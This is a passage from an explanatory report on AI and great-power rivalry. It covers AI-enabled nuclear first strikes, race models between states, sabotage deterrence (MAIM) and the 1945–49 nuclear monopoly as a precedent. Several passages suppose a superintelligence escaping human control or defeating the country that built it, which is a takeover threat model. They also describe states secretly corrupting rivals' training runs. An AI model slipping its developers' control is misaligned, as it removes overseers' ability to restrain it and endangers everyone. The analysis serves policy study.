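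Fearon points out that a strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps. If a thousand steps all had to work, and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, the plan would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent each, it would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. Backups would help with ordinary breakdowns, but not with a mistake that affected everything at once, such as a wrong idea of what the enemy's decoys look like. A general would need about 300 full rehearsals without a failure to be 95 per cent confident, from trials alone, that the plan worked at least 99 per cent of the time.

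AI could run far better simulations than people can, but a leader would have to be convinced to rely on them. Lalwani asks what an American president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to accept that no deception had misled the system, and then fire hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief.

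None of this makes a disarming strike impossible. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that if AI improved in weeks or months, it could open "windows of vulnerability" before the other side had adapted. Fearon's countermeasures all take time, and he says little about how much. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could be ready to strike within two to five years, while a new class of submarine would take five to seven years even if AI did most of the design. Netting and dummy trucks would take much less time. The defender would also see 100,000 interceptors going into orbit, but it might not notice if its rival became much better at reading the satellite pictures it already had.

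The leader would also have to choose between surprise and threats. It could not use a secret capability to make demands. If it revealed the capability, it might get its way without a war, but the rival would start working on countermeasures.

### How long a lead would last

Pimpale estimates that the United States currently leads China by about seven months. He thinks a leader would need two to five years to build the weapons, so the American lead would have to grow, or at least last, while they were being built.

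Rivals can shorten a state's lead in AI in several ways. Researchers change employers and take what they know with them. OpenAI's o1 model introduced a method of reasoning at length before answering, and other laboratories, including DeepSeek in China, soon had models that did the same. Spies could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, although these can fill several terabytes and are harder to smuggle out than an idea. A rival can also train a model on a better one's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with its Claude models.

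Anyone can download open models, so they help even countries with no AI industry of their own. The strongest open models now trail the best models by months, so Pimpale seems too pessimistic about Russia in expecting it to depend on open models that are several years behind.

A government could respond by treating AI research as a military secret. Pimpale thinks this would make leads last longer than they do now, when ideas pass easily between companies. But strict security also slows down the people it protects, as Anthropic has said of its own precautions.

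A rival that copies the software still needs chips and factories, which protects a leader that has more of both. But a country could lead in software and still fall behind in weapons. China has the stronger industrial base, which Pimpale thinks would favour it in a longer race.

Countries also differ in how well they use what they have. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes five mechanisms, including economic growth and the information environment, through which the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI develops. In this framework, AGI can bring dominance only if a country applies it at a reasonable cost. This agrees with Ding's argument that spreading a technology can matter more than inventing it. The first country to build AGI could even lose influence through some of the mechanisms.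 Fearon, for example, expects AI propaganda to leave people more divided and distrustful, which would make it harder for any government to organise the large projects that dominance requires.

Armed forces would also have to reorganise to use AI, as Horowitz found they had to with earlier weapons. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, cites a conversation with Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who compared an organisation that cannot absorb AI to a person facing a feast with their jaw wired shut.

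But slow institutions can hurt the defender as much as the attacker. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it would in about a century at the old pace, and the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines the United States is now building would still not have gone on its first deployment. A navy that plans its fleet decades ahead would have no good way to respond.

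A lead in AI is most likely to last if AI improves itself quickly, rivals cannot steal the results, and the leader can build and reorganise faster than others can adapt. If only the first condition held, the leader would have the most capable software for a while, but other countries would probably have software nearly as good.

### Acting on the belief

The missile gap showed that a government can misjudge a rival's strength and act on that mistake. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state that expects to lose everything if it falls behind in AI might attack its rival's projects first, even if the advantage it feared was never possible.

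Something like this has already happened with missile defence. American defences could not have stopped a full Russian attack, but Russia seems to have developed Poseidon partly because it worried about what those defences might become. China's arsenal has grown from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600. China has also moved towards launching on warning, reportedly in part because it fears an American first strike.

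Such precautions can themselves be dangerous. Missile trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and giving junior officers the power to launch makes an unauthorised attack more likely. Launching on warning leaves very little time to discover a mistake. In 1980 a caller woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say that hundreds of missiles were heading for the United States. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in another call that it was a false alarm.

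The difficulty of rehearsing a strike should discourage an attacker, who needs to be nearly certain of success, but it does little to calm these fears. The defender cannot rehearse the attack either, so it can never show that its forces would survive, and a modest doubt may lead it to build more weapons. In Sytsma's model, when AI was improving itself and the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own, even the strongest package of restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12 per cent of cases. A government that believes this will also want to act before it can tell whether the threat is real.

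The belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently has influenced American policy for years. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer, traces part of Washington's interest in an AI race to this belief. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that China's plans should concern all Americans. It called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI and for tighter controls on exports of chip technology. There were also other reasons for such measures, including commercial rivalry and China's growing military strength.

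China's leaders may not fear that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate the world. Mueller suggests that they might be content to let the Americans get there first, learn from them, and then put the technology to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. If they don't yet have this fear, American officials could create it by announcing that the winner will dominate the world. Lalwani advises governments to choose their words about winning the race more carefully, which would require very little sacrifice.

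## Is a state safer if it races for dominance?

A government that believes the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world has a reason to try to be first, because it would rather dominate than submit to a hostile power. Aschenbrenner made this case for the United States in 2024. The same year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

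Aschenbrenner also thought that racing could make AI safer, because a country with a comfortable lead can slow down to work on safety, which it could not risk in a close race.

A government doesn't have to be greedy or careless to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, so that people could no longer restrain it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which would end in either Chinese dominance or loss of control. A government that thinks Chinese dominance is as bad as loss of control will race, because racing carries the lower risk.

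That comparison depends on treating extinction and defeat as equally bad. The physicist Arthur Compton thought extinction was worse. Discussing the fear that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. If all of the 20 per cent were Chinese victories, anyone who thought extinction more than twice as bad as defeat would hold back from racing.

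The comparison also leaves out how China would respond to an American race. Mateusz, in a post written at the think tank Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that advocates of racing usually run together:

- AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to have that advantage.
- The United States could get it soon enough to justify the cost.
- Trying to get it would still be the best bet after rivals had reacted.

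Someone could accept the first three claims and still reject the fourth.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman dispute the fourth claim but accept, for the sake of argument, the beliefs that make a race attractive. They suppose that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that a race under these conditions would be extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

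**War.** A nuclear-armed rival that understood the importance of superintelligence would see the project as a threat to its existence. It would have to act before the project succeeded, perhaps with a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, hoping that the fighting would not spread. The racing state could avoid this danger if its rival did not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race. It could try to keep the project secret, but even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and large data centres are hard to hide. Or the rival might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety.

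Protecting its research better does not make the race safe for the leading state. If a rival can steal the research, the leader will not stay far ahead, and if the rival can't, it has more reason to attack.

**Loss of control.** An AI able to defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat the country that built it. A decisive lead probably also requires AI to improve very quickly, which leaves little time to develop new methods of control when the old ones stop working. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should expect a greater risk of losing control, but they do not estimate how likely that loss is.

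**Damage to democracy.** The few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Racing also requires speed and secrecy, so courts, legislators and voters would have little chance to impose limits. Both problems weaken the argument that an American victory is preferable because the United States is a democracy.

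A state has to survive all three dangers to win anything worth having. If it had an 80 per cent chance of surviving each, its chance of surviving all three would be only about 50 per cent.

The argument works well against people who justify racing by the size of the prize but ignore what the prize would do to everyone else. It does not show how large the dangers are, or that a state should hold back if its rival will race anyway. Katzke and Futerman also accept that a country can try to stay ahead in technology generally without racing to superintelligence.

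Rendall and colleagues also name three risks, but their first is losing the race. At most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. The second risk is war, which could break out even if nobody planned to attack an AI project. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a government that doesn't know a cyberattack has already crippled its forces may enter a confrontation it should avoid. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would also raise the stakes in the dispute over the island, which could already lead to war.

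Their third risk is losing control. They add that careful governments may not be able to prevent this, because when several projects can each go ahead alone, the least cautious one decides for everybody. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. If five projects have each built an unsafe system, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistakenly judging its own to be safe, the chance that at least one will go ahead is 41 per cent.

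Rendall and colleagues also respond to Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead would give the United States time to work on safety. For this to work, China would have to refrain from attacking while the lead grew. The United States would then have to frighten China into accepting its safety rules, or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. American leaders would also have to want to use their lead for safety, and the Trump administration has promised "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether the AI would do what its makers intended. A lead large enough to leave time for safety work is also the kind that would frighten a rival most.

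### If nobody can win outright

Mateusz asks what would happen if a country raced for a decisive advantage that does not exist. AI progress might stall after producing some useful inventions. Both sides might instead build powerful military AI and end up in a standoff like the Cold War, with proxy wars and a constant danger of something worse. Or one side might get well ahead without being able to dominate, so it would win a war but suffer heavy losses. Advocates of racing seldom explain what a country should do with such a lead. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but still did not get the governments it wanted.

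Two RAND reports also question whether finishing first is the right goal. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) regard an all-out race as a serious risk to American security and would concentrate on making the AI industry harder to disrupt. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares the competition to both a sprint and a marathon, and scores it by the benefit from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. On this measure, a country that came second in the sprint could overtake the winner by coping better with those problems.

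Ignoring AI would still be risky, because a state that falls far behind may be at its rivals' mercy even if they never set out to dominate it. But a state can keep up without trying to get so far ahead that others have to fear for their survival.

### Models of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of this problem, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has its own level of ability and chooses how careful to be, but care slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the more careful it has been, the better the chance of avoiding disaster. Adding teams, or making them more hostile to one another, can increase the danger. So can giving them more information about one another's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much caution it has to drop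 to get ahead.

In that model, disaster was no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows disaster to be worse than that, and uses four variables to determine when two self-interested states would stop racing.

- **The capability gap** is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- **The winner's advantage** is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely. It runs from 0, when losing is just as good, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
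- **The cost of lost control**, *C*, measures how bad a catastrophe would be. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*, and *C* can be greater than 1.
- **Technological uncertainty** is how unpredictable the race is. When it is low, a small lead almost guarantees victory.

Each state either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which harms both sides equally. A state that pauses takes every precaution and causes no catastrophe if it wins. The 15 per cent is a reasonable guess that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more.

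The model has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What the states do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe looks so bad that racing isn't worth it |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each prefers a shared pause but fears pausing alone |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | The frontrunner can afford caution, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
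| Preemption | Both race | Each fears defeat more than catastrophe |

### A worked example

The following numbers are made up to show how the model works. Two states are equally capable. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins 70 per cent of the time. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*.

If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone wins 70 per cent of the time, and 85 per cent of those wins are safe, so its expected payoff is 0.7 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). Its paused rival wins safely 30 per cent of the time, but has a 10.5 per cent chance of suffering a catastrophe caused by the racer. If both race, each wins safely 42.5 per cent of the time, and both face a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

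| What the state expects | If it pauses | If it races |
|---|---|---|
| **The rival will pause** | 0.5 | 0.595 − 0.105*C* |
| **The rival will race** | 0.3 − 0.105*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

Against a rival that pauses, pausing is better when

0.5 > 0.595 − 0.105*C*, or *C* > 0.095 / 0.105 ≈ 0.90.

Against a rival that races, pausing is better when

0.3 − 0.105*C* > 0.425 − 0.15*C*, or *C* > 0.125 / 0.045 ≈ 2.78.

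Below 0.90, each state races no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if both paused, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 2.78, each pauses no matter what the other does. Between those values, each does what it expects the other to do, as in the stag hunt.

In this middle range, the confidence a state needs in its rival drops quickly as catastrophe gets worse.

| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | How likely the rival must be to pause |
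|---|---|
| 1 | 89% |
| 1.5 | 48% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 2.5 | 7% |

Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that an agreement could work with far from perfect verification. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 per cent likely to do the same. But these payoffs make holding back alone only slightly worse than a shared race, even though the argument rests on the assumption that being at a rival's mercy is one of the worst things that can happen to a state. If holding back alone were worth −10 instead of 0, a state would need to be 58 per cent sure that its rival would hold back too.

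The formulas also cover the case where one side is ahead. Suppose *C* is 1 and the frontrunner would win 80 per cent of the time if both states did the same thing. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 20 to 37 per cent by racing, so it races. Under these assumptions, the frontrunner is still safer if it pauses. Pausing reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 6 per cent, which is enough to raise the frontrunner's payoff from 0.53 to 0.58.

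### How much depends on the assumptions

The size of the risk matters a great deal. The table keeps everything else in the equal-states example the same.

| Chance that a racing winner causes catastrophe | Racing always best below | Pausing always best above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | *C* = 4.7 | *C* = 11.7 |
| 15% | *C* = 0.90 | *C* = 2.78 |
| 30% | Never | *C* = 0.56 |

Two governments could therefore agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and still reach opposite conclusions because only one of them believed its engineers.

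Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty makes a pause more attractive, because cutting corners then brings a less reliable advantage. For equal states in a winner-takes-all race, the thresholds calculated from their formulas fall from about 1.6 and 8.9 when uncertainty is low to about 0.8 and 2.2 when it is twice as high. Reducing the winner's advantage also makes a pause more feasible. With low uncertainty and a winner's advantage of 0.7, the thresholds drop to 0.8 and 5.9.

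The most questionable assumption is that a state which pauses can still win. This makes sense if pausing means working slowly and carefully, but not if it means stopping. Suppose a state that pauses has no chance of winning. If its rival races, the pausing state gets −0.15*C*, because it wins nothing and still faces the rival's 15 per cent risk. If it races too, it gets 0.425 − 0.15*C*, which is better however large *C* is. Even a government terrified of superintelligence would then race if its rival did, because pausing would not make it any safer.

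Staying out could still make sense if two racers were more dangerous than one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave a reason to think they would be, since competition leads teams to take less care. If the risk rose from 15 to 25 per cent when both states raced, staying out would be the better choice once *C* exceeded 3.75. Even so, a state has a much weaker case for stopping alone than for stopping together with its rival.

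The model also gives both states the same *C*, but real governments may disagree about it, and one government that takes the danger lightly can be enough to start a race. In the original example, suppose one government puts *C* at 0.5 and the other at 2. The first will race whatever the second does. The second would much rather pause, but against a rival that races it gets 0.125 by racing and 0.09 by pausing, so it races too.

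Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take the danger seriously, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows growing concern among researchers and the public, but the US government's priorities have since changed. The Trump administration's declared aim of dominance suggests that it has a low *C* or thinks the risk is small.

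In the middle range, each state's choice depends on whether it thinks the other is racing. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also doubt that the United States has consistently acted as if it were racing, since it has loosened controls on exporting powerful chips to China.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

These models leave out the possibility of a state stopping a race by attacking its rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival build superintelligence alone, and that the rival, knowing this, would hold back. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

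An attacker would start with small steps and escalate if they failed. It might secretly corrupt a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The main trigger would be a project that let AI systems do AI research without people, since this is the most likely way for a small lead to become a decisive one.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it threatens to attack first, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the nuclear peace lasted because neither side could gain by striking first, and that MAIM reverses this lesson by keeping each side permanently ready to do so.

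*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises other problems by comparing the proposal with standard conditions for successful deterrence. Both sides must know where the red line is, and the state making the threat must be able to see when its rival crosses it. AI research becomes automated gradually, so a government could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage would make rivals accept inspections, but a government would already need the information from those inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

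An attack might also achieve too little. Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of necessary targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Developers who discover that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier copy. In the war games that Abecassis had seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out a more basic flaw in the incentives. A state that gives in to a threat of sabotage loses its AI programme, while one that ignores the threat loses it only if the sabotage works. If the programme is all it stands to lose, it might as well continue. The attacker could fix this by threatening something worse, but that would mean threatening a wider war.

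Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that governments will spy on each other's projects and prepare to disrupt them whether or not anyone calls it a strategy, so it would be better to agree on warnings, inspections and gradual steps. They also deny that deterrence requires exact red lines. The United States has hinted that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no country has tested how devastating the attack would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to react. They add that even unsuccessful threats could help, because the rival would have to spend money and effort on protecting its data centres.

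Abandoning MAIM would not remove the temptation to attack. But a government that has publicly promised to attack may find it harder to wait when the evidence is unclear, and the signs it would be looking for are very hard to see from outside. The analogy with cyberattacks is also weaker than it looks, because a country knows when its power grid has failed but may not know how much of a rival's research is still done by people.

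How useful a delay would be depends on what the attacker does with it. If the two sides are only months apart, as the United States and China seem to be, sabotage that delays the leader by six months could remove most of its lead. The attacker could use that time to negotiate a shared slowdown or to get ahead. The leader could not know which the attacker intended, and would probably assume it meant to get ahead.

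Delaney uses his own judgement to estimate the probability of each step, taking the United States as the leader. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will respond with sabotage, and if it does, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months.

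### Would a rival really go to war?

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a rival would start a preventive war over AI. Political leaders tend to treat superintelligence as science fiction, so they may not be frightened enough to attack, and an attack might not work. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop what looks like ordinary commercial research. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, in a 2025 working paper for RAND, also consider a preventive attack unlikely.

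Some of these reasons would disappear when they were most needed. If leaders could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, they would stop thinking of it as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again to avoid permanent domination.

The case for an attack depends heavily on whether it would work. Suppose a government sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival will dominate it. An attack would halve that chance to 15 per cent but carry a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war. The attack makes sense if being dominated is more than a third as bad as nuclear war, and many governments might think it is. But if the attack would only delay the rival, cutting the chance of domination by 3 percentage points, it makes sense only if being dominated is more than about 1.7 times as bad as nuclear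 war.

The best historical comparison is with attacks on nuclear programmes. In a 2010 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked such programmes or seriously considered it. The study found that states were more likely to do so when they had fought the other country before, when its foreign policy interests differed greatly from their own, and when its government was highly autocratic. The United States and China fought each other in Korea and disagree about a great deal, so this pattern gives some reason for concern. But the study covered attacks on countries without nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's programme in 1963 and 1964, before it had tested a bomb, and even then decided against it.

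The results of the best-known attacks since 1980 vary.

| Attack | Target | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | The Osirak reactor | Iraq started a larger, secret weapons programme, which inspectors dismantled after the 1991 war |
| Israel on Syria, 2007 | A reactor at al-Kibar | Syria did not rebuild it |
| The Stuxnet computer worm on Iran, around 2009 | Centrifuges at Natanz | Iran replaced the broken machines and continued |
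| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan | Early American estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to about two years |

Stuxnet is the closest precedent for the sabotage that MAIM would involve. According to MIRI, this sophisticated attack probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. The June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear programme did far more damage, but they also left outsiders knowing much less about it. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify where its stock of highly enriched uranium was.

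AI would be a harder target in some ways than a nuclear programme, which needs rare material and a few specialised plants. A company can copy a trained AI to another building in hours, and its researchers would still know how they had made it after an attack. However, the largest data centres are conspicuous and would take years to replace, and the world depends on a handful of factories for its best chips. Hendrycks and Khoja believe this makes today's projects very vulnerable. But if a government expected an attack, it could spread its computers among smaller, better hidden sites, as Iraq hid its nuclear work after 1981. That would make it harder for a rival to attack the project or check whether it had stopped.

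## What did the United States do with its nuclear monopoly?

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. People in and around its government argued for attacking the Soviet Union, for sharing or giving up the bomb, and for keeping it and waiting. American officials faced a similar choice on a smaller scale in the early 1960s, when they considered attacking China's nuclear programme. The monopoly years remain the best-documented case of what a state does with such an advantage.

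### What the bombs could do

For the first three years the United States had very few bombs. The table gives the totals that the Department of Energy (1993) eventually published. *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* (Gartner) gives higher totals from another series.

| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) | Total explosive power, in kilotons (Department of Energy) |
|---|---|---|---|
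| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4,190 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9,530 |

The United States could have used fewer bombs at short notice than even the lower totals suggest. In April 1947 the civilian commission that had just taken over the country's atomic weapons told President Truman that the stockpile probably held parts for seven bombs, none of them assembled. A crew of about forty needed two days to assemble a bomb, and in early 1948 only about thirty aircraft could carry one.

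Military planners wanted far more bombs than the country had. In September 1945 the army air forces asked for at least 123, and ideally 466. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought this excessive. The stockpile did not reach the lower figure until 1949. A war plan from December 1948 called for dropping 133 bombs on seventy Soviet cities, when the stockpile held about fifty.

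In May 1949 a committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of that attack. The *Harmon Report* (1949) predicted up to 2.7 million deaths, another 4 million casualties, and a temporary loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to weaken its leaders' control over the people, and it thought the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe and the Middle East. The Soviet Union had just won a war in which about 27 million of its people died, ten times the report's upper estimate of deaths. The committee still favoured using the bomb early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly.

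By Bostrom's standard, the monopoly was not a decisive strategic advantage. The United States could have done terrible harm to the Soviet Union but probably could not have imposed its will on it, and the monopoly ended before the arsenal became large.

### Proposals to share or give up the bomb

Some scientists wanted to prevent a nuclear arms race even before the bomb had been tested. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating international control. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, but he had mainly made the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

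In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the War Department a report on the consequences of using the bomb. They argued that Soviet scientists could repeat the work within a few years, that the United States could not corner the world's uranium, and that having more bombs than a rival would not protect crowded American cities from a surprise attack. They concluded that safety would have to come from an international agreement. The Franck Report warned that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would make it much harder to persuade other countries that the United States wanted such weapons abolished, and asked for a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island instead. If an agreement seemed unlikely, the scientists preferred to delay even the demonstration, because the arms race would begin in earnest once everybody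 knew the bomb worked. Four leading physicists who advised the government answered that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had overseen the bomb's use. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, written a month after the attack on Nagasaki, Stimson (1945) proposed making an offer directly to Moscow. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would lock away the bombs it had if all three countries promised never to use one without the consent of the other two.

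In July, Stimson had doubted that the United States could safely share the discovery until the Soviet Union became freer. By September he thought that demanding such a change would only cause resentment, and he wrote that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". He accepted that his offer might help the Soviet Union get the bomb a little sooner. But he thought the timing, whether four years or twenty, mattered much less than whether the Soviet Union was a willing partner when it succeeded. He warned that if the Americans kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet suspicion would grow and the chance of a lasting agreement might disappear.

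Stimson's advice was good only if Stalin preferred mutual restraint to gaining an advantage, as in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and Stimson offered little evidence on whether he did. His memorandum also contained no plan for checking whether the Soviet Union had stopped work on a bomb. Still, he proposed giving Moscow a veto over any American use of the bomb, which was far more than Washington offered it later.

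The cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. His successor, Robert Patterson, fully supported it in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. James Forrestal, the navy secretary, compared the idea to earlier attempts to buy Hitler's understanding. Truman never made the offer.

He preferred a plan by Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organiser of wartime science, which would move in stages from exchanging scientific information, through inspections, to converting the bombs to peaceful uses. Bush wanted to work through the United Nations, which Stimson had advised against because he thought the Soviets would not take a large conference seriously. According to a history published by the Energy Department's information office, OSTI, Secretary of State James Byrnes liked this route partly because he would not have to deal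 with Moscow directly on matters of substance. Byrnes asked what the country would do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush suggested keeping the bomb material in storage, unassembled, and inviting foreign inspectors to see it once an inspection system was working. The government did not do this, although according to the memorandum, in the records published by the Office of the Historian, the only drawback was that the United States would need time to prepare the material before using it.

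### From Acheson-Lilienthal to Baruch

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 was the most detailed plan of the period for international control of atomic energy. A group of consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer worked it out for a State Department committee. They did not trust inspection alone, because if every country could run its own reactors, inspectors would have to determine what each one was for. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. Any such plant run by a country would then be proof of cheating, whatever its stated purpose.

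The consultants also planned for the system's collapse. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no government would be far ahead if each seized the plants on its own soil. The United States would have given up its monopoly in return for early warning that a country was trying to build nuclear weapons. Some current proposals for joint control of AI borrow from this design.

Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union (OSTI), but Baruch made enforcement central to his plan. In his speech on 14 June, he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and said that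 no country should be able to veto it (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). He pointed out that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, leaving little time for debate. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that could help make bombs | The authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them | Governments keep them |
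| Uranium mines | The authority owns them | Private or national, under the authority's supervision | Governments keep them |
| Existing bombs | The United States hands them over in the last stages | The United States gives them up once controls and penalties work | Owners destroy them within three months |
| Punishment of cheating | Left open | Certain, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the veto intact |

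Much of the argument that followed was about the veto, which probably mattered less than either side implied. Dean Acheson, the journalist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, all criticised Baruch's insistence on abolishing it. Wallace explained that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to act, even to declare war, whatever the Security Council decided. Abolishing the veto would not make that war any easier to fight, but to Moscow it meant that a body in which the United States could count on a majority could legally authorise an attack.

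### Who would disarm first

The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Washington wanted controls before disarmament, while Moscow wanted a ban before it would seriously discuss controls, and each had good reason to refuse the other's order. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that neither side changed its position in the six months after Baruch's speech.

Baruch wanted a survey of the world's uranium as one of the first steps. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its mines and admit foreign inspectors while the United States went on making bombs. If the stages had lasted from the start of 1947 to the end of 1949, and American production had continued as it actually did, the arsenal would have grown from 9 bombs to 170. American planners also badly needed information about targets in the Soviet Union, which inspectors might have supplied. The United States could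 have withdrawn after the survey, having given up almost nothing, an option Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Wallace made a similar complaint to Truman in July 1946, saying that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game.

Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, with no international inspectors to check whether Stalin was building his own. If the two sides had agreed at the end of 1946, Western Europe would have faced the Soviet army by the spring of 1947 without the weapon that the Americans relied on to offset it. Losing the bombs themselves would have mattered little, because the United States had only nine and could have replaced them in under three months at its 1948 production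 rate. The much greater danger was that it would stop production while a rival secretly continued.

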